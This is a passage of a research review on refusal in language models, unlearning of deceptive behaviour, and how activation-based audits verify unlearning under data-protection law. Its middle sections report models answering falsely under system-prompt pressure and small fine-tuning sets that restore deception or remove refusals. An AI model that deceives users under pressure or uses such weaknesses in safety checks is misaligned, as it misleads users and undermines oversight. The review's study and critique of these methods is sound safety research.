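Recognising harm appears to be a separate step from refusing. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), activations at the end of the user's instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful. A few tokens later, in the standard text that follows every instruction, they cluster by whether the model will refuse. The two groupings don't always correlate strongly. In a task designed to separate them, strengthening the harmfulness direction and strengthening the refusal direction had opposite effects on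 the reply, so a model can lose one representation and keep the other.

### When ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusal

Developers often fine-tune a safe model on harmless data to adapt it to a new task, and find that it then refuses less. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined whether the fine-tuning destroys the model's recognition of harm or only stops that recognition from affecting the output. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and gave some copies extra safety training with 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned each model on 100 ordinary instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model answered and its accuracy on MMLU.

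| Model | Harmful requests answered, before | After | MMLU, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6.2 | 75.4 | 68.6 | 55.0 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0.0 | 85.7 | 66.5 | 52.5 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0.0 | 59.6 | 63.1 | 47.2 |
| Qwen | 7.3 | 63.6 | 74.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0.0 | 72.4 | 74.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0.0 | 67.5 | 73.7 | 68.7 |

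Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as mild, which fits Qwen better than Llama. The Llama model with 256 safety examples lost a third of its advantage over guessing on MMLU, where guessing scores 25 per cent.

Guo and colleagues used the logit lens on the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples to follow refusal through the layers. At each layer, they took the highest score of any token that would begin a refusal and subtracted the highest score of any token that would begin a compliant answer. In the safe model, this margin became positive near the output. After ordinary fine-tuning, the refusal score on harmful requests still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, and the margin never became positive. They conclude that the refusal signal survives but compliance overrides it in the late layers. Their comparison uses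 only harmful requests. If the refusal score rose just as much on harmless ones, the rise would be weak evidence that the model recognises harm.

Next, they ran the same request through both models and copied the safe model's activation at one layer into the fine-tuned model, at the position where the reply begins. If $m$ is the margin at the output, the effect is

$$\frac{m_{\mathrm{patched}}-m_{\mathrm{fine\text{-}tuned}}}{m_{\mathrm{safe}}-m_{\mathrm{fine\text{-}tuned}}}.$$

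Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9 per cent of the difference. This is weak evidence because a high figure was nearly guaranteed. The head computes the token scores from that activation alone, so the figure would be exactly 100 per cent if fine-tuning had left the head and the final normalisation unchanged.

The results for the other layers are more informative. The effect grew with depth, which suggests that the fine-tuned model's late layers turn even the safe model's activations towards compliance. But part of the increase may come from the method, which copies the activation at only one position. The layers above also take input from the other positions, which still hold the fine-tuned model's activations.

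A third piece of evidence concerns the weights. Guo and colleagues found that the largest Fisher information value for refusal answers in part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. They interpret this as a sign that fine-tuning disrupts a fragile pathway near the output. But Fisher information also grows whenever the model becomes less confident in the answer. The slope of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so if the probability of a refusal falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the squared slope rises 2,500-fold. The rise may therefore be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause.

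Refusal was also easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought the share of harmful requests answered back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 instructions, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. This resembles the relearning tests for forgotten facts, but without their main control, which here would be a model that had never learned to refuse. Starting the reply with "I'm sorry" also lowered the share, from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in one model and from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in another. This is weaker evidence that the models still recognised harmful requests, because most texts that begin with an apology go on to decline.

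Harmful training data may do deeper damage. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on only ten harmful examples and measured its refusal cone as training went on. If $B_0$ and $B_t$ contain the cone's $k$ directions before training and at step $t$, the drift is

$$1-\tfrac1k\lVert B_0^\top B_t\rVert_*,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values. The drift is 0 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 1 if they are at right angles. It rose steadily, activations on harmful requests aligned less and less with the original cone, and the model answered more harmful requests. In this case, the representation of refusal itself seems to have moved. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they used different training data and different measures. Neither the drift nor its correlation with unsafe answers shows that the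 drift caused them.

### Unlearning deception while keeping the facts

Unlearning can also target the link between a situation and a behaviour. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, studied two reasoning models with 32 billion weights, QwQ-32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. They collected questions that a model answered truthfully in a neutral setting but falsely under pressure. For most of these questions, the pressure came from a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) that told the model to please a user who believed something false. The model needs to keep the fact to answer honestly, so unlearning should not delete it.

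One method, counterfactual distillation, trains the model to reproduce, when under pressure, the reasoning and answer it gave in the neutral setting. On new questions, this training lowered the rate of deceptive answers from 66.6 to 0.7 per cent in QwQ and from 50.4 to 2.5 per cent in the DeepSeek model.

Tang and Khanna then trained linear probes at every eighth layer to tell pressured prompts from neutral ones. The probes were 99 per cent accurate before unlearning and 93 to 99 per cent accurate after it. At layer 8, the direction that separates the two kinds of prompt changed little, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 in QwQ and 0.95 in the DeepSeek model. At layer 56, the average position of the pressured prompts' activations along the original direction changed sign, from +176 to −171 in QwQ and from +210 to −126 in the DeepSeek model.

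Tang and Khanna infer that the model still detects the pressure, and that unlearning adds an opposing shift in the late layers. The high probe accuracy is unsurprising, because pressured and neutral prompts contain different text, which even a model with no concept of pressure could encode. The change of sign is more specific to the edit, but zero has no special meaning on this scale. Interpreting the change requires comparing the positions of pressured and neutral prompts after unlearning, and the reported figures don't include the neutral positions. Tang and Khanna also tried to predict from the original models' activations which questions would produce a lie, but the probes did little better than chance, so these results can't show whether a tendency to deceive survived unlearning.

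The relearning results are stronger evidence that it did. Training on ten deceptive answers raised the rate at which a text-matching test flagged false answers from 1.1 to 65.2 per cent in QwQ and from 4.9 to 82.5 per cent in the DeepSeek model. As a control, Tang and Khanna gave the same ten examples to the original models, which then gave in on only 44 and 31 per cent of the questions where they had previously held firm. A hundred steps of training on honest answers hardly changed the unlearned models.

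Counterfactual distillation had a side effect that Tang and Khanna call context blindness. The unlearned models kept only 2 of 30 secrets that the system prompt asked them to keep, whereas the originals kept 27 and 28. QwQ's compliance with harmless formatting instructions in the system prompt fell from 94.2 to 74.8 per cent. The probes could still identify which prompt the model had received, but the model used it less. Information that is present but unused is a partial success when the goal is to forget a fact, but here it damaged the model's ability to follow its system prompt.

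Their own method, PACT, adds a short passage to the target reasoning in which the model notes the pressure and decides not to give in. It also trains the model on harmless system prompts. Deception fell to 1.0 and 2.5 per cent, and the models kept 28 and 25 secrets. Ten deceptive examples still restored most of the deception, raising the flag rates to 59.3 and 78.6 per cent. Tang and Khanna ran the probes only on counterfactual distillation, so it isn't known whether PACT produces the same late shift.

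They also tried simulating the relearning attack during counterfactual distillation. This limited flag rates to 4.0 and 10.7 per cent after ten examples. With 25 examples, QwQ's rate still rose to 85.7 per cent, and the models used their context even less than before. Their reasoning under pressure mentioned the user in only 7 and 4 per cent of cases.

### Protecting or auditing safety by geometry

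If safety had its own set of directions, a developer could keep those fixed and fine-tune the rest. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a set in five Llama and Qwen models. They found the main directions of the weight change between each base model and its aligned version. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on maths problems, harmful replies or a mixture, and kept only the part of the resulting weight change that lay along those directions.

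The alignment directions strengthened both useful and harmful learning. In Qwen2.5-3B trained on the mixture, the leading half of these directions preserved about a third of the gain in maths accuracy and two fifths of the rise in harmfulness, compared with about a quarter and a fifth for an equal number of random directions. Removing the alignment directions reduced both the gain and the rise, with no selective effect on harmfulness.

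Ponkshe and colleagues also measured how far the main directions of two changes overlap:

$$\mathrm{overlap}=\frac{\lVert Q_V^\top Q_W\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V,k_W)}.$$

Here $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ contain the $k_V$ and $k_W$ main directions of the two changes. The overlap is 0 if the two sets are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. The greatest overlap was between harmful training and maths. If safety had its own region, alignment and harmful training should have overlapped most, since both act on safety. In the activations, two sets of harmful prompts likewise did not consistently overlap more with each other than with maths prompts.

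Ponkshe and colleagues' activation test doesn't establish their conclusion that safety is not linearly separable. Suppose harmful prompts have the activations 1 and 2 on a line, and harmless ones have −1 and −2. Both sets span the same line, so their overlap is 1, yet a threshold at zero separates them perfectly. The result is therefore compatible with a refusal direction, but it is evidence against defences that assume a direction important for safety is important only for safety.

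*RefusalGuard* shows that such a defence can still be useful. Asif and Amiri freeze the original weights and learn small edits to the activations for the new task, penalising any part of an edit within the refusal cone. Their models answered about as few harmful requests as the originals and remained competitive on the new tasks. This approach can work even if the cone has uses besides safety, as long as the model can learn the new task without large edits within the cone.

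A model's refusal direction is a less reliable check of its safety. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in turn. In some runs, they mixed in 500 safety examples and trained the model to produce the supplied replies, to match the original model's token scores, or to do both. The table gives the cosine between the original and final refusal directions, the percentage of harmful requests answered, and the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests refused.

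| Training | Mistral: cosine | Harmful answered | Harmless refused | Llama: cosine | Harmful answered | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.000 | 52.1 | 13.0 | 1.000 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | 69.6 | 3.9 | 0.891 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| With safe replies | 0.718 | 1.0 | 66.4 | 0.827 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| With original scores | 0.976 | 46.7 | 18.1 | 0.995 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
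| With both | 0.960 | 7.1 | 60.5 | 0.992 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Training on safe replies rotated Mistral's refusal direction about as far as training on the tasks alone, but the model trained on safe replies answered 1.0 per cent of the harmful requests and the other answered 69.6 per cent. Training to match the original scores kept the direction almost intact, with a cosine of 0.976, yet the model still answered 46.7 per cent, partly because the original Mistral was not very safe and keeping its direction also kept that weakness. The original Llama was much safer, but among the Llama models, too, the one whose direction rotated most answered the fewest harmful requests.

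A model can also learn to refuse without relying much on its own refusal direction. In Llama, 71 per cent of refusals depended on that direction after the model had learned to match the original scores, but only 6 per cent did after training on safe replies. An auditor who monitored that direction at that layer would miss most of what caused refusals in the model trained on safe replies.

### How far the parallel with unlearning goes

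Safety fine-tuning and many unlearning methods change a model's answers but leave much of its internal encoding in place. This is a fault when the goal is to remove hazardous knowledge, and finding more of that knowledge with a probe than in a model that never learned it is evidence that the removal failed. Refusal, however, depends on the model encoding the difference between harmful and harmless requests. It would be worrying if a probe could no longer find that difference, because a model without it would refuse too much or too little.

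Intact representations also make both kinds of edit easy to reverse, which can help or harm the developer. Guo and colleagues restored refusal with only ten examples, and Tang and Khanna restored deception with the same number. Refusal lasts only if the link from recognising harm to refusing survives further training, and evidence that a model still recognises harm does not show whether that link will survive.

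A developer may want both kinds of change, so that the model recognises and refuses a request for a dangerous pathogen, but also lacks the detailed knowledge to answer if the refusal fails. Recognising the request takes some knowledge of the subject, though much less than answering it. Whether a developer can remove the details without weakening recognition depends on how much their encodings overlap. Testing this would require running a harmfulness probe and a relearning test for the hazardous facts on the same edited model.

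## Can activations verify a claim that something was unlearned?

In the tests so far, researchers could inspect their models' internals, retrain the models and choose their training data. Someone who asks a company to delete their photographs from a model can do none of this. When the company reports that the model has unlearned the photographs, how well anyone can check depends on what the company lets them inspect.

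### What each kind of access allows

A customer who can only query a model and see its outputs can measure accuracy on the forget set, compare the model's probabilities before and after unlearning, or look for signs that particular examples were in the training data (membership inference). An auditor who can record activations can also run a probe or a similarity measure. With access to the weights, the auditor can also compute gradients and search for concept vectors, and with permission to fine-tune the model, they can run relearning tests.

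Other checks use evidence from training, such as markers planted in the data, records that an auditor can replay, or cryptographic proofs. These checks fit Thudi and colleagues' conclusion that unlearning is a property of the procedure, but they require the developer to prepare the evidence in advance or keep the records.

A model can pass tests of its outputs even though its internal activations haven't changed. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, measured how often five tests of image classifiers catch such a model. The table gives these rates, along with the time each test took on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. A class request is a request to unlearn a whole class, and a sample request is one to unlearn particular images.

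| Test | Access | Time per check | Preparation | Unchanged models rejected, class requests | Sample requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the forget set | Outputs | 0.8 s | none | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| LiRA (membership inference) | Outputs | 1.6 s | 5.8 hours | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| TAPE (compares probabilities) | Outputs | 1.1 s | 113 s | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| TruVRF (compares gradients) | Weights | 91.2 s | none | 15.7% | 79.6% |
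| RUV (compares activations) | Activations | 4.4 s | none | 99.5% | 99.8% |

More access to a model doesn't guarantee a better test of unlearning. TruVRF needs the weights, but the gradients it measures depend partly on the model's outputs. When the request was to unlearn a class, it failed to flag most of the models that had been left unchanged.

### Four measures of change

Zhou and colleagues developed the last test in the table, Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV). The auditor needs the original model, the unlearned model, the forget set, an equal number of retained examples as controls, and a set of reference examples. Both models run in software that records their activations without revealing their weights. For a class request, RUV uses only the activations just before the head. For a sample request, it averages over the earlier blocks of layers.

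RUV gives every example four scores. Two of them measure how far two sets overlap, using the number of members they share divided by the number in either:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

If an image has ten nearest neighbours in each model and five of them are the same, $J$ is 5/15, or one third.

| Score | What it compares | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Activation route shift | Which units are active, and which are strongest | $\tfrac12[1-J(B_o,B_u)]+\tfrac12[1-J(A_o,A_u)]$ |
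| Representation shift | The direction of the activations | $1-\cos(z_o,z_u)$ |
| Neighbourhood persistence gap | The ten nearest reference examples | $1-J(N_o,N_u)$ |
| Manifold rank drop | Closeness to examples of the same class | $r_o-r_u$ |

The subscripts $o$ and $u$ mark the original and unlearned models, and $z$ is the list of activations. $B$ is the set of units with positive activations, $A$ is the 10% of units whose activations have the largest magnitude, and $N$ is the set of neighbours. RUV computes $r$ by measuring an example's similarity to the nearest reference example of its class, then ranking that similarity among the reference examples' similarities. An image that falls from the 60th percentile to the 10th has a rank drop of 0.5.

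High scores alone prove little, because any further training moves activations. RUV therefore subtracts the controls' average score from the forget set's average:

$$G_j=\operatorname{mean}_{\text{forget}}S_j-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{control}}S_j,$$

where $S_j$ is score $j$ after rescaling. Drift that affects the whole model raises both averages and cancels out. For sample requests, the controls also come from the same classes as the forget images. Without any controls, accuracy fell from 99.1 to 84.2 per cent on class requests and from 95.7 to 77.4 per cent on sample requests.

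A permutation test then estimates how large a gap could arise by chance. RUV shuffles the labels "forget" and "control" among the examples 1,000 times and recalculates all four gaps after each shuffle. If $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the average and standard deviation of the shuffled gaps, the real gap becomes

$$Z_j=\frac{G_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

RUV takes the second-largest of the four $Z$ values and accepts the claim of unlearning if that value exceeds the corresponding value in about 95 per cent of the shuffles. At least two scores therefore have to be high. If each score had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the four were independent, there would be at least one false alarm 18.5 per cent of the time, but at least two only 1.4 per cent of the time. The real scores are related, so RUV shuffles all four together and sets the threshold for the combined rule.

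Accuracy on sample requests was also higher when two of the four scores had to agree than when only one or all four were required. It was 95.7 per cent with the second-largest value, which requires two scores, 90.1 per cent with the largest, which requires one, and 86.4 per cent with the smallest, which requires all four.

### How often the decision is right

Zhou and colleagues tested RUV on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FaceScrub, a set of face photographs labelled by person. They used six unlearning methods, including full retraining, SCRUB and SalUn. RUV's accuracy averaged 98.9 per cent on class requests and 94.9 per cent on sample requests, which covered a tenth of the training images.

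Those averages cover only models that had gone through unlearning, so they are acceptance rates. About one in twenty honest sample requests would fail the audit. The rates of correct rejection come from separate experiments on models trained in some other way.

| What happened to the model | Correct decision | Class requests | Sample requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, average of six methods | Accept | 98.9% | 94.9% |
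| Further training on all the data | Reject | 98.9% | 94.7% |
| Unlearning of different data | Reject | 97.6% | 93.7% |
| Further training on the forget set | Reject | 96.8% | 92.9% |

Partial compliance is harder to catch. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues retrained models after removing only some of the data in the request. When they removed a quarter of it, RUV accepted 6.8 per cent of the models on class requests and 3.7 per cent on sample requests. When they removed three quarters, it accepted 84.2 and 64.7 per cent, so an auditor using RUV could easily pass a company that had kept a quarter of the data it should have deleted.

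### A change in the activations is not an absence

RUV's accuracy measures how often it correctly judges whether an unlearning procedure ran, not whether the procedure removed anything. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RUV accepted 99.0 per cent of SalUn's class removals. With the same dataset and architecture, Gao and colleagues' linear probe still identified 92.57 per cent of the forgotten class's images after SalUn. The two studies trained separate networks, but their results suggest that RUV regularly accepts models whose activations still reveal the class.

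The small three-class network shows how this can happen. Edit 1 reverses A's row in the head and leaves the features alone, so all four scores are zero and RUV rightly rejects it. Edit 4 makes A's feature a hundred times stronger, but the scores don't depend on length, so RUV rightly rejects that too. Edit 2 cuts the link to the second feature and moves A from (0, 2) to (0, 0). The set of active units and the direction both change only for A inputs, so two scores agree and RUV accepts the edit. But the A detector one layer below still outputs 1 on every A input, and RUV doesn't check that layer for class requests.

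An edit might also pass RUV without losing any information at the audited layer. A fixed shift like the one in Dang and colleagues' variant of RMU, applied to a class of images, would probably raise the first two scores, and raising two is enough to pass.

Zhou and colleagues tested a case in which activations change but the knowledge stays. They trained models for ten more epochs on the forget set with the correct labels, and RUV rejected 96.8 per cent of these models on class requests. This was a mild test because the original networks already classified about 98 to 99 per cent of the forget images correctly, so the extra training had few errors to correct and may have moved the activations only slightly. A harder test would use edits that thoroughly rearrange a class's activations but leave the class easy to identify from them, as random-label training does.

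Passing the permutation test is also weak evidence that the change is large. With $n$ images in each group, shuffling makes the gap vary by about $\sqrt{2/n}$ standard deviations. For a CIFAR-10 class, which has 5,000 training images, this is 0.02, so a $Z$ value of 3 corresponds to a gap of only 0.06 standard deviations. That gap is statistically significant, but the scores of the forget images and the controls would still overlap almost entirely.

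Comparing activations on the same inputs cannot rule out that the weights still allow fast relearning, as Kaleem found after RMU. A rule simpler than RUV's also failed Kaleem's calibration; it compared how far forget and control activations had moved. RUV is more careful statistically, but researchers would have to run it on models with known contents to find out whether it avoids the same errors.

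Even the narrower conclusion, that activations changed specifically for the forget data, depends on Zhou and colleagues' assumption that the activations the auditor receives come from the submitted model. They also leave open how an auditor would confirm that the company deploys that model. RUV can't be used if the company no longer has the original model. All their experiments used image classifiers.

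A failed audit can be more informative than a pass. If a company says it retrained a network without a class but the activations show no change specific to that class, the claim is probably false, because RUV accepted 99.5 per cent of the networks that really had been retrained that way.

### Running the reference through the test

A usable unlearning test must accept retrained models, and RUV does. Yang and Yeung show that a test can look reasonable and still reject them. Their tests use token probabilities instead of activations, but the requirement applies to any verification method.

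For each of the 45 combinations of model and random seed, a base model learned four invented facts to forget and four to retain. The reference model had the same training without the facts to forget. Teaching the two sets together matters because otherwise restoring the base model would count as perfect unlearning. Here, restoring it also loses the retained facts.

The researchers began with a certificate with fixed thresholds. To earn it, a model had to show no sign of remembering the forgotten facts, and its loss on the retained facts had to be at most 0.5 nats. (A loss in nats is the negative natural logarithm of a probability, so 0.5 nats corresponds to 61 per cent.) The model also had to pass a round-trip test, in which the researchers retaught it the forgotten facts and checked that its predictions on other text came back to within 0.5 nats of the original taught model's.

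Only 3 of 820 unlearned models met all the conditions, but this is poor evidence that unlearning fails, because the retrained reference met them in only 1 of the 45 cases. Even the taught model, which had learned the retained facts, met the retention threshold in only 4 cases. Its median loss on those facts was 1.20 nats, or a probability of about 30 per cent, so the threshold required better recall than training had produced. The round trip also caused some of the failures, because repeating the lessons shifted any model's predictions. The taught model failed its own round trip in 31 cases.

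The test that survived this audit is a one-sided screen for remaining knowledge. For each fact $x$, it calculates how much the unlearned model's loss differs from the base model's:

$$\Delta(x)=\mathrm{loss}_{\text{unlearned}}(x)-\mathrm{loss}_{\text{base}}(x).$$

The screen subtracts the base model's loss from the unlearned model's loss, both on the forgotten facts and on similar invented facts that no model ever learned. It uses phrasings that appeared in neither the teaching nor the unlearning. If the differences are significantly lower for the forgotten facts, the model still retains some information about them. Subtracting the base model's loss corrects for some facts being easier to guess. General damage to the model raises the loss on both groups, so comparing them corrects for that too.

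Yang and Yeung tested the screen once on a sealed set of phrasings. It rejected the taught model in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44. But acceptance means only that the screen found no evidence of remaining knowledge. Only 28 per cent of the 322 unlearned models that passed were shown to have as little knowledge of the forgotten facts as of the comparison facts, within the variation that retraining produces.

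To measure that variation, Yang and Yeung trained the reference three times for one model in each of five families. In the median family, two such references differed by at most 0.93 nats, or a factor of about 2.5 in probability, for 90 per cent of the facts. This figure was 0.82 nats in the most consistent family and 2.92 in the least, and three repetitions give only a rough estimate. An auditor who demanded a closer match than this would reject models that had never seen the data.

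With thresholds based on the reference's own results and this noise instead of fixed ones, 38 of the 820 models passed, in 15 of the 45 cases. Twenty-nine of those 38 came from the Qwen family, which had the most noise and therefore the largest tolerance. With the smallest tolerance applied to every family, only 4 models passed. These thresholds also require the retrained reference, which a company using unlearning normally doesn't have.

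### How many facts a verdict needs

A screen can be incapable of rejecting anything if it has too few facts to compare. Suppose there are $m$ forgotten facts and $n$ comparison facts. If the model knows none of them, every way of ranking them is equally likely, and the chance that the forgotten facts take the $m$ lowest places is one in

$$\binom{m+n}{m}.$$

No result can be stronger evidence than that. An auditor who tests $K$ models and wants at most a 5 per cent chance of any false rejection has to start with a stricter limit of $0.05/K$ for the strongest result. Rejection is therefore possible only if

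$$\binom{m+n}{m}\ \ge\ \frac{K}{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=0.05.$$

With 20 models, the right side is 400. Four forgotten facts and four comparison facts make the left side only 70, so even a model that remembered everything would pass. Yang and Yeung found that this version of the screen excluded none of the 820 models. With 16 comparison facts, the left side is 4,845, and the screen excluded 498 models. Adding comparison facts takes little effort because the researchers only have to run them through the finished models.

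The same reasoning limits what one person can check. With a single forgotten fact, the left side is $n+1$, so testing one model requires at least 19 comparison facts, and testing 20 models requires at least 399. Meeting the bound makes a rejection possible, but doesn't make it likely, because the person's fact would have to rank below every comparison fact.

RUV has a similar problem with a single photograph. With one forget image and one control, the labels can be assigned in only two ways, so no result can be significant at the 5 per cent level. Zhou and colleagues' sample requests covered between 1 and 20 per cent of the training data, far more than one person's pictures would usually make up.

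The screen also needs a base model from before the facts were learned, which is hard to find if the facts were in the original training data. It fails when a model can infer the forgotten facts from the rest of its training. On TOFU, the retrained model's loss was about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten answers and about 8 on unrelated questions, because it had learned the style of the forgotten answers from the other authors' answers. The screen therefore rejected every unlearned model.

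Yang and Yeung prove a general version of this limit. If two situations look the same to an auditor but a retrained model would predict the fact in only one of them, under their assumptions no rule based on what the auditor observes can choose correctly in both. They suggest estimating the difference by putting the supporting evidence in the base model's prompt and measuring how well the model then predicts the fact. In a controlled experiment, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true difference.

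### What the law asks a company to show

These tests can't be used to settle a legal question until someone decides what the law requires. Bogen and colleagues stress that removing the influence of data and preventing outputs are separate goals. A model retrained without someone's phone number may still produce that number, since it has learned what phone numbers look like. It may also infer a person's health from details in the prompt and patterns learned from similar people. A filter can block such answers, but it leaves the training data's influence in place and may have to store the information it blocks.

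Which goal matters depends on the request. If a company used someone's data without consent, retraining without the data might satisfy the request even if the model can still infer things about that person. In a 2019 case, the EU's Court of Justice accepted a form of suppression, requiring Google to remove links from search results for users in the EU but not necessarily to delete the underlying data.

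In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) considered when an AI model counts as anonymous and so falls outside the GDPR. According to Enzai's *European Data Protection Board adopts opinion on AI Models*, it must be unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data went into the model or extract their data through queries. A change in activations doesn't show that either is unlikely. Attempts to extract data through queries test the second condition directly, and probes or relearning tests may find personal data that those attempts miss.

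Companies have a reason to want such evidence. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* explains that if a company built a model unlawfully, authorities may fine the company, restrict its processing, or order it to retrain the model or erase some or all of the dataset. But according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, the earlier breach shouldn't make later use of the model unlawful if the company has since made the model anonymous and can show that using it involves no personal data.

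France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, says in *AI and GDPR* that large language models may contain personal data. The National Law Review reports that, in the CNIL's view, people's rights cover the model as well as the dataset, unless the model is anonymous. However, the CNIL also considers the complexity and cost of responding to individual requests, according to Hunton's *CNIL Publishes Recommendations on AI and GDPR*.

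PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* reports that a company may retrain periodically and handle many requests at once. If retraining would be disproportionate, the company has to use robust output filters or similar measures. The CNIL prefers general rules against producing personal data to a list of people who have complained.

A company that followed this advice and installed a filter would fail RUV, because a filter doesn't change the model's activations. The company could truthfully say it had blocked the outputs, but not that the model had unlearned the data. An auditor therefore has to know which claim the company made before choosing a test.

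Verification can also conflict with deletion. RUV requires the forget set and the original model, which the person wants the company to stop keeping. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* adds that a company that can't identify the people in its data need not keep the training data just to answer requests, for example by considering retraining. Such a company may have nothing to give an auditor. Deadlines also limit the time for verification. California's privacy law gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, or 90 with an extension.

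Bogen and colleagues expect judges and regulators to accept reasonable best efforts from developers rather than require a perfect result. Audits of activations could support a developer's claim to have made such efforts by showing that an unlearning procedure ran and affected the right data. They would only weakly support a promise that nobody can recover the data.

Safety policymakers often want more than that. An interim scientific report prepared for the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, which Bogen and colleagues quote, suggests that unlearning could help remove capabilities useful for making biological or chemical weapons. A change in activations on hazardous texts is poor evidence that such a capability is gone, because a user may supply the missing information in a prompt or restore the capability by fine-tuning. The risk is greatest for models with public weights, since the developer can't force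 users to keep an output filter and anyone can fine-tune the model. For those models, a relearning test imitates what an attacker would do.
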